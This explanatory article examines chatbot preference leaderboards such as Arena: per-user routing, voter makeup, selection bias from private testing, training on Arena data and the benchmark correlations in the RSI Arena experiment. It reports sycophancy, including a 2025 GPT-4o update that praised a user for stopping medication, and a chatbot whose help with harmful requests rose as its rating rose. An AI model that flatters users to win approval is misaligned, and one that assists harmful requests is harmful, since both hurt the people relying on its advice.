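Models with higher benchmark scores were more popular in this sample. In a simple version of the analysis, ten more points on an older version of the Artificial Analysis index were associated with a 0.25 rise in utility, enough to win 56% of battles. The rise in utility fell to 0.11 when the analysis included accuracy and style. More capable models therefore seem to owe about half of their advantage to more accurate and better-formatted answers. The study did not measure what explains the rest, which might be depth, clarity or more careful training for conversation.

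### Choosing a model for each person

If people want different things, a chat service could please more of them by using more than one model, which engineers call routing. Fradkin and colleagues tested routing by collecting ten models' answers to 4,916 prompts and simulating 1,000 users whose tastes followed the estimated distribution. The baseline gave everyone an answer from Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model the average user liked best.

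A router that used the prompt to pick the answer most likely to please the average user had a 54% win rate against the baseline, Gemini. It picked Gemini's answer for 61% of prompts, and each of those counts as half a win. A router that also used each user's tastes had a 65% win rate. On Arena's scale, these win rates correspond to leads of about 28 and 108 points. Using each user's tastes accounted for 69% of the total gain in utility.

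The personalized router also chose models with lower benchmark scores, averaging 63 on the Artificial Analysis index, compared with 70 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 68 for the router that used only the prompt. It chose Gemini for 29% of answers and split the rest among the other nine models. In this simulation, Gemini would be the best choice for fewer than half of users even if each had to use one model for everything, so a company that bought the model with the highest average score would give most people something other than their favorite.

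Part of the gain came from having ten answers to choose from, because a model's answers to the same prompt vary. Fradkin and colleagues tested this by having Gemini 2.5 Pro answer each prompt ten times. Picking the best of those answers for the average user won 56% of the time, slightly more than picking from ten different models. Using different models helped only when the router took the individual user's tastes into account. It then won 65% of the time, compared with 61% when it chose among ten Gemini answers.

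Generating ten answers and discarding nine takes a lot of compute. When the router had to choose a model before seeing any answers, it won only 50% of the time using the prompt alone and 54% using the prompt plus tastes learned from 40 earlier votes. Telling one model what the user likes worked much better. Gemini 2.5 Pro won 68% of the time with such instructions, against 65% for the ten-model router on the same prompts. But links accounted for 42% of the gain from the instructions, and the estimates count broken and working links equally, so a broken link could raise predicted preference without helping the user.

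These are predictions, since no person voted on the routed answers. The same estimates of users' tastes were used to choose the answers and to grade them, so errors in the estimates would make the router look better than it is. The sample is also old. The 73 models in it that the Epoch Capabilities Index covers have an average score of 131, about the level of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Newer models may be more alike or may adapt better to each user, and either would reduce the gains from routing. Fradkin and colleagues warn against relying on the exact gains.

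The biggest uncertainty is whether people's preferences are stable over time. The study treated every battle as coming from a different person, so it cannot distinguish someone who always likes tables from someone who happened to want one that day. A service can learn only stable preferences from past votes, so if much of the variation in preferences is temporary, personalization would help less than the simulations suggest.

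### One voter's ranking

Researchers need many votes from each person to find lasting differences between voters. *Personalized Benchmarking* (Gârbacea, Wang and Tan, 2026) used an early set of Arena votes to study 115 people who had each judged at least 25 battles. It ranked about 20 models separately for each person and compared each ranking with the overall one using a rank correlation, ρ. A ρ of 1 means two rankings match, and 0 means they are unrelated.

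The average correlation was 0.04 with the Bradley–Terry model, and 57% of the voters were below 0.1. With chess-style Elo updates, the average was 0.43. Gârbacea and colleagues conclude that a single global leaderboard is actively misleading for choosing a model, but they have too few votes to support such a strong conclusion.

The 115 voters wrote an average of 59 prompts each, which gives each voter about six battles per model across 20 models. A model that wins 60% of its battles in the long run has about an 18% chance of losing more of its first six than it wins. Personal rankings based on so few battles would differ from the overall ranking even if all voters had the same tastes.

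A rough calculation shows how much. With six battles, the standard error of a model's share of wins is about 20 percentage points, or roughly 140 rating points. Suppose the models' true ratings have a standard deviation of 110 points, which is plausible for an early field that mixed GPT-4 with small open models. If everyone agreed completely, the expected correlation between one person's ranking and the true one would be about

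110 / √(110² + 140²) = 0.62

If all voters agreed, the expected correlation for someone with only 25 battles would be about 0.45. Most voters probably had fewer battles than the average of 59, because a few very active people, including one with 380, raised it. Complete agreement would therefore probably produce an average correlation of 0.5 to 0.6, not far above the 0.43 observed with Elo. Dividing 0.43 by 0.55, the middle of that range, suggests that a typical person's true ranking has a correlation of around 0.8 with the overall one. Voters probably do differ, but most of the apparent disagreement under Elo could be noise.

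The 0.04 is harder to explain because both methods used the same votes, so real differences in taste cannot account for the gap between them. Gârbacea and colleagues suggest that the Bradley–Terry model is more sensitive to individual preferences. It seems more likely that Bradley–Terry estimates are unreliable with so little data. If a language model wins all its battles, its best-fitting strength is infinite, and a model with a long-run win rate of 75% will win six out of six about 18% of the time. The ranking then depends on how the software handles infinite or missing values. Elo avoids this because each vote can move a rating only a limited distance. But even an unstable fit should keep some of the agreement that Elo finds, so the calculation may also contain an error.

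The paper's statistical tests don't resolve this, because they compare the correlations with zero rather than with the correlation that identical tastes would produce. A better test would split each person's votes in half and check whether a ranking based on one half predicts the other half better than the overall ranking does.

Even far more votes can be too few to rank models reliably. Roongta, Gaddipati and Huynh (2026), in *SlopBench*, asked visitors which of two texts was the sloppier piece of AI writing. Each of their 18 models had at least 142 recorded comparisons, more than 20 times as many as a typical voter made for each model in the Arena data, but they still found the crowd's ranking too noisy to confirm or contradict their own.

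Gârbacea and colleagues also tried to predict each person's ranking from what they asked about and how they wrote. Their predictions had 35% less error for the Elo ratings and 12% less for the Bradley–Terry ratings than guessing the average ranking for everyone. The researchers tested the predictor on only 18 people and used the same 18 to choose its design, so the true improvement is probably smaller.

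The topics people asked about varied a lot. One person asked mainly about history and government, and another covered more than 20 topics. People with the same tastes could rank models differently because they need them for different things. Arena's category rankings would help with differences in topic, but not with a dislike of long answers.

### Who votes

Arena's voters are volunteers, and most of what outsiders know about them comes from their prompts. The main fields in LMArena's public data include the conversation, the vote and a session identifier, but not the voter's age, education or country. In the spring and summer of 2025, about 26% of new prompts involved programming, 12% creative writing and 7% mathematics. Slightly more than half were in English. Fradkin et al. and Gârbacea et al. analyzed only English prompts, so their estimates may not apply to prompts in other languages.

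Some voters also have more influence on the ratings than others. About 70% of the votes were the first in a sitting, and the rest came from people who continued the same conversation, in one case for 118 votes. The ratings include all of these votes. Including the later ones lowered the scores of all the Gemini models and raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. Since September 2025, Arena has removed votes from people whose voting patterns look arbitrary, but this doesn't make the remaining voters representative.

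Scale AI requires its voters to register, so it has better information about them. Their median age is 31, and 58% are under 35. About 89% have a college degree, and 57% have a graduate or professional degree. Asia accounts for 32% of them, North America for 25% and Europe for 20%. People who voted in fewer than 20 battles cast 95% of the votes, so no small group of enthusiasts dominates. Arena's voters may well be young and highly educated too, but we can't conclude that from Scale AI's figures.

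An unrepresentative group of voters distorts a ranking only if its preferences differ from those of the wider population. Suppose people under 35 choose model A over model B 56% of the time and older people are evenly split. If 58% of voters are under 35, A leads by about 24 rating points. If only 40% were, it would lead by about 17. That seven-point difference could reorder models that are nearly tied, but it would not move a weak model to the top. The effect would be larger for a product aimed mainly at one group, such as a tutor for schoolchildren, whose users hardly appear among Scale AI's voters.

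Differences in method can easily look like differences between voters. Before Scale AI corrected its leaderboard for style, Gemini 2.5 Pro was first and GPT-5 Chat second. After the correction, GPT-5 Chat was first and Gemini 2.5 Pro fourth, with the same votes. When two sites rank different models first, their statistical corrections may be the reason, so we can infer little about their voters unless both sites use the same corrections.

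### Whether ratings reward persuasiveness

Some commentators suspect that preference ratings increasingly measure how persuasive a model is, in the sense that its answers look better than they would after careful checking. People usually vote before checking, and developers train their models on similar votes. Training could therefore make answers more convincing without making them more correct. The problem should grow as models take on questions that are too hard for the voter to judge.

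Their evidence is that ratings rose faster than expected in 2025. A straight line fitted to earlier models predicted about 1,406 for GPT-5, and Arena rated two versions of it at 1,430 and 1,442. Gemini 2.5 Pro was rated 1,455, about 70 points above what the line predicted for its release date. It did badly on a test of whether chatbots encourage users' delusions.

The trend is weak evidence because several other things changed at the same time. More models began to reason before answering, which improved their answers to hard questions. Arena redesigned its site, a larger share of prompts were hard or about programming, and style control became the default. The original trend line was also based on few models, and there was no strong reason to expect progress to be linear. The delusion test shows that a popular model can behave badly, but not that the bad behavior won it votes.

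Style control also limits how much persuasion could explain. If models were rising in the rankings because their answers had become longer and more heavily formatted, style control would remove most of the gain. Persuasion would have to work through something else, such as flattery or confident wording. OpenAI's trouble with an overly agreeable version of GPT-4o in 2025 suggests that flattery is a real possibility. The evidence for confident wording is weaker. Fradkin and colleagues found that assertive wording slightly reduced an answer's chance of winning and that tentative wording reduced it only a little more, so an assertive answer would beat an otherwise identical tentative one about 51% of the time.

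Better evidence comes from whether voters notice errors. In Fradkin and colleagues' data, when the two answers in a battle had different accuracy scores, the higher-scoring one won 58% of the time. When one answer was in a higher accuracy group, it won 64% of the time. Voters therefore do better than chance. When the less accurate answer won, the LLM judge must sometimes have scored accuracy wrongly, and the voter may sometimes have knowingly preferred a more useful answer with a small error. Arena's founders reported that its votes agreed well with expert raters' votes, which also suggests that voters are not just picking the most impressive-looking text.

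Experts can have the same blind spots, however. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji asked crowd workers, experts and language models to rate answers with deliberate flaws. Answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. This is stronger evidence than a correlation in Arena's votes because the researchers planted the errors themselves. People can reward an answer for looking complete and well written even when it is wrong, though the study doesn't show how often that happens on Arena.

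So there is good reason to think ratings partly reward how good an answer looks, but much less to think persuasion explains their recent rise. Even without persuasion, ratings are not very sensitive to rare mistakes. Suppose two models are identical except that one makes a serious error, scoring 3 instead of 10, in one answer out of 20. By Fradkin and colleagues' estimates, the average voter would reject the faulty answer about 79% of the time. But each model would win half of the other 19 battles on average, so the reliable model would win just 51.4% overall. That is a lead of about ten rating points, compared with the almost 70 a model would gain by writing answers three times as long.

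## How developers' testing and tuning change the ratings

Developers can make several versions of a model, test them on Arena under code names and release the one with the highest rating. They can also train a model on the kind of answer that Arena's voters tend to prefer. Either method can raise a rating without making the model better at anything else.

### Llama 4 Maverick

On 5 April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Meta advertised an Arena rating of 1,417, which put Maverick in second place, but noted in the announcement that the rating belonged to an "experimental chat version", not the one people could download. The experimental version wrote long, chatty answers full of emoji, while the downloadable version's answers were much plainer.

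Arena responded by publishing more than 2,000 of the experimental version's battles. It said Meta should have made it clearer that this version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", and that Meta's interpretation of the rules did not match what Arena expected of developers (statement reproduced on Simon Willison's blog, 2025). Arena then tested the downloadable version, which came 32nd, behind models that were months older, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

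The two versions shared a name and presumably the same pre-training, so most of the difference probably came from how Meta tuned them for conversation. Style control lowered the experimental version only to fifth place, which suggests that length and formatting explain just part of its success. The case doesn't show that the experimental version was worse at practical tasks. Its rating of 1,417 would have been a fair measure of how much voters liked the released model if Meta had released that version, but it misled people because the version they could download was a different one.

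### Why the best of many scores is too high

The experimental Maverick was one of many candidates. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Shivalika Singh and colleagues analyzed about two million battles and records of 243 models from 42 developers. Arena's public data left out unreleased models, so the researchers also used a script to collect 5,864 battles from the site between January and March 2025. In each battle, the script asked both models who they were, then asked an easy question, such as the capital of England, and voted for a tie.

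*The Leaderboard Illusion* counted 27 unreleased models from Meta, ten from Google and seven from Amazon. According to the paper's conference version, Meta then released one model, which appeared in second place. The counts are approximate because they depend on what the models called themselves, and a few of the Meta models identified themselves only once or twice. A separate check of Arena's leaderboard for questions about images found 16 more from Meta.

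Picking the best of several scores produces an upward bias even if all the versions are identical. Suppose chance moves each measured rating either 10 points up or 10 points down, with equal probability. A single test is right on average. A developer who runs two tests and keeps the higher score will be 10 points too high unless both came out low, which happens a quarter of the time. The average error is therefore

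¾ × 10 − ¼ × 10 = 5 points

With three tests it is 7.5 points, and with five it is 9.4.

Real errors follow something closer to a bell curve. If the measured ratings of N versions have a standard deviation of σ, the highest will on average exceed the mean by

expected lead = c × σ

where c is 0.56 for two versions, 1.54 for ten, 2.00 for 27 and 2.25 for 50. When the versions are identical, σ is just the noise from a limited number of votes. Singh and colleagues put this noise at about 347/√n points after n votes, which is 11 points after 1,000 votes and 6.3 after 3,000.

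Versions usually do differ, and then the winner is partly lucky and partly better. The variances add up:

σ² = σ²(real) + σ²(noise)

On average, real superiority and luck contribute to the winner's lead in proportion to these two variances. The table gives the results in rating points. "Bias" is how far the published score exceeds the rating that the chosen version would get with unlimited votes. For the last two columns, we assume that the versions' true ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points.

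| Versions tested | Bias, identical versions, 1,000 votes each | Bias, identical versions, 3,000 votes each | Real gain, differing versions, 3,000 votes each | Bias, differing versions, 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 4 | 11 | 1 |
| 10 | 17 | 10 | 29 | 3 |
| 27 | 22 | 13 | 38 | 4 |
| 50 | 25 | 14 | 43 | 4 |

Noisier estimates increase the bias. Bigger differences between versions reduce it, because luck has less influence on which version wins, but they also increase the developer's total gain. A developer with 27 differing versions would publish a score about 42 points above its average version, and 38 of those points would be real, because voters would continue to prefer the chosen version. New votes after release gradually remove the bias but not the real gain.

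Testing many versions can mislead people who use the ratings to compare developers. Suppose company A's versions average 1,200 and company B's average 1,220. If A tests 27 versions and releases the best, while B submits only one, A's published score will average about 1,242 and B's 1,220. Voters really would prefer A's released model, so the ranking of the two models is correct, but it would be wrong to infer that A is better at building models.

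A real gain in votes may also have little to do with better content. Suppose tone and layout account for three-quarters of the variance in the versions' true ratings, content accounts for the rest, and the two are unrelated. Of the 38 points, about 29 would then come from tone and layout and about ten from content. Style control would remove only some of the 29, because it doesn't adjust for tone.

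### How Arena replied

An early version of *The Leaderboard Illusion* estimated that private testing could add about 100 points to a score. Arena objected that this number came from a simulation with an arbitrarily chosen spread and was unrelated to Arena's data. In a technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, it added that the simulation drew scores from a bell curve without using the Bradley–Terry model and confused real differences between versions with random error. Arena ran its own simulation, starting from real battles, and found that the highest-scoring of 50 identical versions would be only about 11 points too high after 3,000 votes. It also pointed out that the bias shrinks toward zero as new votes come in.

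Singh and colleagues now use the Bradley–Terry model and estimate a gain of about 50 points for 20 versions, although a summary box in the paper still gives 100 points for ten. For 50 identical versions, their formula gives 17.7 points, but it is an approximation that overestimates the gain for so few versions. The more exact calculation in the table gives 14, so the two sides roughly agree on how much luck alone adds. For 20 versions to produce a gain of 50 points, their true ratings would need a standard deviation of about 26 points.

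Cohere, where most of the researchers worked, tried this on the real site by submitting two identical copies of its Aya-Vision-8B model. They scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Arena replied that the confidence intervals overlapped, and a 17-point gap is indeed well within chance. Cohere also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them. That gap is about 2.2 times its standard error, so it probably reflects a real difference. One pair isn't enough to estimate how much versions typically differ, but it makes a standard deviation of 20 or 30 points seem plausible.

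Arena had a good answer to the charge that the published scores are badly wrong. It considers helping developers find their best version part of a benchmark's job, and it publishes scores only for the models that developers release. But this does not address the advantage of testing more versions. In *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* (2025), Simon Willison complained that Arena's first replies did not discuss this advantage. He wanted the leaderboard to show how many versions each developer had tested and how the unreleased ones had scored. That would let readers tell whether a family of models was consistently strong or had one lucky or unusually well-tuned member.

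The two sides also disagreed about whether private testing was open to everyone. Arena said it had published its policy on unreleased models in March 2024, that any developer could submit as many versions as the site had room for, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025. Cohere said it had tested none before starting the study, and the researchers found no private models from academic labs. Arena also promised to state explicitly that developers could test several versions, which suggests its earlier policy had not made this clear. Developers who knew about the policy and had many versions to test benefited most, even if the same rule applied to everyone.

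Cohere had an interest in the study's outcome because it sells language models and competes on the leaderboard. The Decoder noted that Arena's practices may put Cohere at a particular disadvantage. Some of the study's researchers had also submitted models, which they disclose. These interests are a reason to check the claims, but the selection effect follows from simple arithmetic regardless of who reports it.

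### What Arena changed

In its May 2025 policy, LMArena (2025) said that all developers could test multiple versions. If a developer had tested more than ten at once, the site would mark the released model's score as provisional until it had received 2,000 votes after release. The company also said it would publish a list of retired models and release all the votes behind the public leaderboard. In September 2025, Arena extended the warning to every model that had been tested anonymously and called such scores preliminary.

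These labels reduce the effect of luck. If a rating pools 3,000 pre-release votes with 2,000 post-release votes, the bias for the best of 27 identical versions falls from about 13 points to 8. But at the 1,000-vote minimum for listing, the bias could be as high as 22 points. The label therefore matters most in the first few days, when a new model gets the most publicity.

Arena also closed the loophole that Meta had used. By April 2026, a developer who wanted an early score for a model had to confirm in writing that it would release the same model, and Arena would remove the model from the leaderboard if the released version differed. This rule covers only models that appear on the leaderboard before their public release, but those would be the easiest to switch.

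*The Leaderboard Illusion* also recommended a ban on withdrawing scores and a limit on private versions, perhaps three per developer at a time, but Arena adopted neither. The current version of Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* still allows developers to test several versions and withdraw them without disclosing how many they tried. Arena now promises to release only a fraction of its data, so outsiders may not be able to check the whole ranking. People can also try to manipulate any public vote, so Arena uses bot detection, voting limits and other checks.

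### Training on Arena's data

Private testing gives developers data as well as a score. A developer that runs its own model for Arena receives every prompt that visitors send to that model, so a company whose models appear more often learns more about what voters ask. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all this data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together had received 29.7%.

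Arena said the researchers had credited open models with 8.8% of the leaderboard's battles when the true share was 40.9%. Much of this disagreement is about the definition of "open", because the lower figure covers only fully open-source models and leaves out open-weight ones such as Meta's Llama. The paper's current estimates are 8.9% for open-source models and 29.7% for open-weight models, which add up to 38.6%, close to Arena's number.

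Individual models also appeared at very different rates. On one day in January 2025, an unreleased Google model took part in 52 of the 152 battles that the researchers sampled (34%). The highest daily rate for Reka, a small startup, was 3.3%. These figures come from each developer's busiest day, and a company with more models has more chances at a high rate, but chance can't explain a difference this large. Arena said that showing the best models more often gives visitors a better experience. That is sensible for a website, but it gives the most data to companies that are already ahead.

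Old prompts can help a developer prepare for new ones. Of the prompts Cohere's models received in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January 2025, or 9% counting near-copies. Arena's stream of new questions therefore makes memorization harder but does not rule it out. A developer can also see from the prompts which subjects and languages are common and adjust its training to match.

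To estimate how much training on this data could help, the researchers fine-tuned three copies of a Cohere model with 7 billion parameters, which was small for the time. They kept the amount of training fixed and varied only the share of examples that came from Arena. GPT-4o judged each copy against Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts taken from Arena. The researchers also tested the copies on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects.

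| Share of training examples from Arena | Win rate on Arena-Hard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, a relative gain of 112%. Arena objected that no people voted in the experiment, so it can't establish a gain on the live site. The researchers had chosen Arena-Hard because its rankings have a 98.6% correlation with Arena's. But that correlation comes from models trained in many different ways, and it could weaken once a developer trains on data from the same source as the test. GPT-4o may also rate what the models learned higher or lower than people would.

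The MMLU results suggest that the extra wins did not come from broader academic knowledge, which is unsurprising, since a short round of fine-tuning rarely adds much of it. The model might still have become better at following instructions or explaining things, which MMLU barely measures. The experiment is therefore good evidence that Arena data helps a model do well on Arena-like prompts, but it does not show how much of the improvement would be useful elsewhere. AI agents have since trained chatbots on votes as well, in the second stage of *RSI Arena*.

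### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Developers also collect ratings from their own users. ChatGPT users can rate answers with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and in late April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o trained using these ratings in a new way. Users soon noticed that the model had become sycophantic, telling people what they wanted to hear. In one widely shared exchange, it congratulated a user who said they had stopped taking their medication. OpenAI began to withdraw the update after about three days.

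OpenAI explained what had gone wrong in a post on 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. It had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward, a score that guides training, while making several other changes. It believed the combined changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also said that user feedback can favor agreeable answers and had probably made the problem worse.

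Before its release, the update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and decided to release the update because of the positive results. The company later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI made several changes at once and this is its own diagnosis, so we can't tell how much of the problem the thumbs data caused. The explanation is plausible because ChatGPT's users, like Arena's voters, usually judge an answer before they find out whether it helped. Suppose someone asks whether to put their savings into a weak business idea. An enthusiastic answer may earn an immediate thumbs-up. If the business fails a year later, nobody changes the vote, so the developer's data still records the answer as a success. Training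 on such data can raise approval while making the advice worse.

Arena's voters have some protection against flattery because they see two answers. A flattering reply looks less impressive beside one that points out a serious flaw in the user's plan. A ChatGPT user normally sees only the flattering reply. But the comparison helps only if the other reply is candid and the voter welcomes the criticism. If every developer trains for approval, both answers may flatter, and the ratings will show only which model flatters more skillfully.

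Approval data is still useful because a thumbs-down often points to a real failure, such as a refusal or a misunderstood request, and a model that learns to avoid those becomes more popular and more useful. The risk is greatest when an answer can please someone without helping them, and developers need another measure to detect this. For factual questions, it could be an accuracy check. For advice, it might be a test of whether the model changes its assessment when the user seems emotionally invested.

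### Who pays Arena

Arena began as a university research project but now earns part of its money from the companies it ranks. In September 2025 it launched AI Evaluations, a paid service that gives AI developers and other businesses detailed analyses based on feedback from Arena's visitors. By June 2026 the company's annualized revenue had reached $100 million, or roughly $8 million a month (Constantin, 2026, *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*). Its chief executive acknowledged that customers pay by use and that the income is not recurring, so it could fall quickly if a few large customers left.

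In October 2026 Arena raised another $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion, up from $1.7 billion in January. HedgeCo.Net's report, *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026), names Lightspeed Venture Partners and Khosla Ventures as the lead investors. Lightspeed has also invested in Anthropic, and Khosla in OpenAI, so some of Arena's owners have a financial interest in how particular models rank.

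Arena presents itself as independent. In its funding announcement, quoted in a Chinese news report, IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), it said the world needs a neutral third party to check whether AI is safe in real use and behaves as people expect. Alongside the funding, Arena introduced a ranking of how often models do things users did not ask for, attribute statements to the wrong source or falsely claim to have finished a task. Several OpenAI models were near the top of the first version, and Claude Opus 5.5 was sixth. This ranking could catch some problems that preference votes miss, but it also gives Arena influence over another measure its customers care about.

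Credit rating agencies have a similar conflict of interest, because bond issuers pay for the ratings. There is no public evidence that Arena has changed a score to please a customer, and doing so would be risky. Its customers compete with each other, so raising one customer's score would anger the others, and the rankings would lose their value if people stopped trusting them.

Arena's conflict of interest is more likely to influence its rules than any individual score. All the large developers benefit from testing versions privately, withdrawing weak ones and getting detailed information about what voters like. If Arena limited each developer to three private versions, it would lose some goodwill among its biggest customers, and the change would mostly benefit small developers and readers of the free leaderboard. The paid service also sells developers information that helps them tune their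 models for Arena's voters. Arena would be easier to trust if it published how many versions each developer tested and how much each paid.

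## How closely preference ratings follow benchmark scores

Commercial models differ in both pre-training and post-training, so it is hard to tell why their ratings and benchmark scores agree or disagree. *RSI Arena*, an October 2026 experiment by Huang and colleagues, removed the difference in pre-training by having ten AI agents each turn the same pre-trained model into a chatbot. It then compared the chatbots on 20 benchmarks and in blind votes.

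### Ten chatbots from one base model

The base model, from NVIDIA, had about 30 billion parameters and had never learned where an answer should end. The agents ran on frontier models from ten developers, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Each had up to six days, 1,000 hours of GPU time and $300 for its own model calls, and chose its own training data and methods. The agents were told that the results would be judged by people and on hidden tests, but not which tests.

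NVIDIA had already released its own chatbot made from the same base, NVIDIA Instruct, which served as a yardstick. For each benchmark, the researchers calculated

progress = 100 × (chatbot's score − base score) / (NVIDIA Instruct's score − base score)

On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, the base model scored 34.2% and NVIDIA Instruct scored 64.3%. The chatbot that Kimi K3 trained scored 60.6%, which closed 88% of that gap, so its progress was 88%. A chatbot's overall progress was its median progress over 12 benchmarks. The median left out eight others, four that tested safety and four on which NVIDIA Instruct scored too close to the base model for the formula to work.

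People compared the chatbots for four days, online and at a conference in San Francisco. The researchers removed unreliable votes, including those cast too quickly for the voter to have read both answers, which left 1,291. They based the ratings on the 795 votes from comparisons without web search. GPT-6 Astra's chatbot made the most progress (76%) and had the highest rating of the ten. With style control, it was about level with NVIDIA Instruct, at 1,095 to 1,094.

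Across the ten chatbots, progress and preference rating had a rank correlation of 0.73, or 0.72 with style control. Ten chatbots are too few to measure a correlation precisely, and by the usual approximation the true value could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.9. Removing GPT-6 Astra's chatbot lowers the style-controlled correlation to about 0.6.

### Which benchmarks agreed with the voters

Individual benchmarks differed much more. The table shows how several measures correlated with the ratings before style control.

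| Measure | Rank correlation with human rating |
|---|---|
| WildBench (realistic chat requests) | 0.95 |
| Arena-Hard (difficult prompts from Arena) | 0.85 |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 0.82 |
| Median length of the chatbot's answers | 0.78 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 0.77 |
| Overall progress on 12 benchmarks | 0.73 |
| AIME 2026 (competition mathematics) | 0.10 |
| HMMT February 2026 (competition mathematics) | −0.30 |

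WildBench and Arena-Hard both use an LLM judge to grade whole answers, which is close to what voters do. But the highest of 20 correlations is usually high partly because of luck. If all 20 benchmarks had a true correlation of 0.73 and independent errors, we would expect the highest to be about 0.93. When the researchers repeated the comparison with new versions of the chatbots, WildBench's correlation was 0.79.

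AIME was too hard for most of these chatbots, so its low figure doesn't show that voters are indifferent to mathematical ability. The test has 30 problems, and nine of the ten chatbots scored 20% or less, including three that scored zero. The other chatbot, which Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 trained on long worked solutions, scored 67% but came eighth in the human ratings. In 8.6% of its answers to voters, it used up its space on hidden reasoning, and the site had to ask it for a final answer. Reasoning at such length helped it on AIME but probably lost it votes.

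Some benchmark scores were also poor measures of capability. GPQA requires each answer to end with a line in a fixed format. The chatbot trained by Step 5 Preview left that line out of 1,504 of its 1,584 answers, so it scored 2.3%, far worse than guessing. Someone reading those answers would hardly care about the missing line.

Ranking the chatbots by how much they wrote would have predicted the votes at least as well as their progress on 12 benchmarks did. The longer answer won 72% of the decisive votes. It won 57% when it was less than 1.2 times as long as the other and 81% when it was more than 6.7 times as long. Controlling for style narrowed the range of the ten ratings from 365 points to 208 but barely changed their order, so their correlation with the benchmarks stayed almost the same.

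### What changed after the agents saw the votes

In the second stage, each agent received the 213 to 276 battles its chatbot had taken part in and had three more days to improve the chatbot. Voters in a new arena then compared the ten updated chatbots and NVIDIA Instruct, which had not changed. Huang and colleagues measured the gap between each chatbot's style-controlled rating and NVIDIA Instruct's before and after the updates.

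Eight of the ten chatbots improved by this measure, and the median gain was 28 points. But all ten changes depend on NVIDIA Instruct's rating in the first arena. It joined that arena only on the third day, and its confidence interval ran from 990 to 1,200. If its rating was 28 points too high, the median gain would be zero. The experiment also had no group of agents that trained for three more days without the votes, so we can't tell how much the votes helped.

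An error in NVIDIA Instruct's rating would shift all ten gains equally, so it cannot affect their correlation with changes in benchmark progress, which was −0.19. With ten models, the true correlation could plausibly lie between about −0.7 and 0.5, so the result is no evidence of a link but doesn't rule out a moderate one. Benchmark progress also changed by a median of only two percentage points, which left little variation to compare with the gains.

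DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's first chatbot had a median answer of 61 tokens and the lowest rating. Its second chatbot had a median answer of 508 tokens and gained 172 points relative to NVIDIA Instruct, while its benchmark progress rose by only four percentage points. The rating gain remained after style control, which suggests that the original answers had been too short to be useful. Ratings did not depend only on length, however. Step 5 Preview's chatbot gained 98 points with answers of about the same length as before, and GPT-6 Astra's chatbot stayed level with NVIDIA Instruct while its median answer fell from 519 tokens to 305.

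MiniMax M3.1 Flash's chatbot gained 68 rating points while its benchmark progress fell by 18 percentage points, mostly because many more of its answers lacked the format that the scoring programs required. Its score on a test of how much it helps with harmful requests also rose, from 2.6 to 24.5 out of 100. Its agent had trained it on its own answers to public prompts, not on the votes, so the votes did not make it less safe, but the result does show that a chatbot's rating can rise while its safety gets worse.

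### Skills that voters notice

Other studies mostly find overall correlations between 0.7 and 0.9. Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, tested 60 models on 44 tasks, then used factor analysis to look for a few underlying skills that would explain why the same models did well on the same tasks. The method assumes that

task score = Σ (model's skill × how much the task depends on that skill) + task-specific noise

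Maimon and colleagues identified eight skills. Across the 13 models that Arena had also rated, a model's average score on these skills had a rank correlation of 0.73 with its Arena rating. Scores for general language understanding and specialist knowledge correlated well with the ratings, but those for numerical precision and graduate-level reasoning correlated only weakly. The researchers think voters reward fluency and confident recall and overlook qualities that take careful checking. Another possible reason is that few people on Arena ask questions that require graduate-level reasoning.

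A plain average of the 44 task scores had a correlation of 0.86, higher than the eight skills. The best single task, which required combining facts from several Wikipedia articles, reached 0.97. The researchers conclude that votes depend heavily on this kind of question answering, but luck could explain much of the 0.97. With only 13 models, if every task had a true correlation of 0.7 and independent errors, the highest of the 44 measured correlations would be about 0.92. It would be about 0.97 if the true correlation were 0.86.

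Agreement also depends on whether a benchmark tests the abilities voters need. Sainz, Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages*, collected 12,890 votes from Basque speakers on models' answers in Basque. Benchmarks in Basque had rank correlations above 0.80 with the votes, but Spanish benchmarks on average did not follow them. Some of the models had little training in Basque, and adding Basque text to a model's training could raise its rating by more than 300 points. Differences that large are easy to detect with either votes or benchmarks. In the *Estonian Native Large Language Model Benchmark* (2025), scores on school exams had a correlation of 0.86 with human ratings.

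Small samples are a problem throughout this research. *Putting HUMANS first* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.85 between benchmark scores and users' satisfaction, based on seven models that process audio. *Correlating and Predicting Human Evaluations of Language Models from Natural Language Processing* (2025) compares only four models, few enough that two unrelated rankings would match perfectly by chance one time in 24.

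Benchmarks don't agree perfectly with each other either. Epoch AI's *benchmark correlations* reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs drawn from 17 benchmarks, the same as the correlation between progress and preference in *RSI Arena*. The two correlations come from different groups of models, so the match is partly a coincidence, but a preference rating seems to agree with a typical benchmark about as well as another benchmark would.

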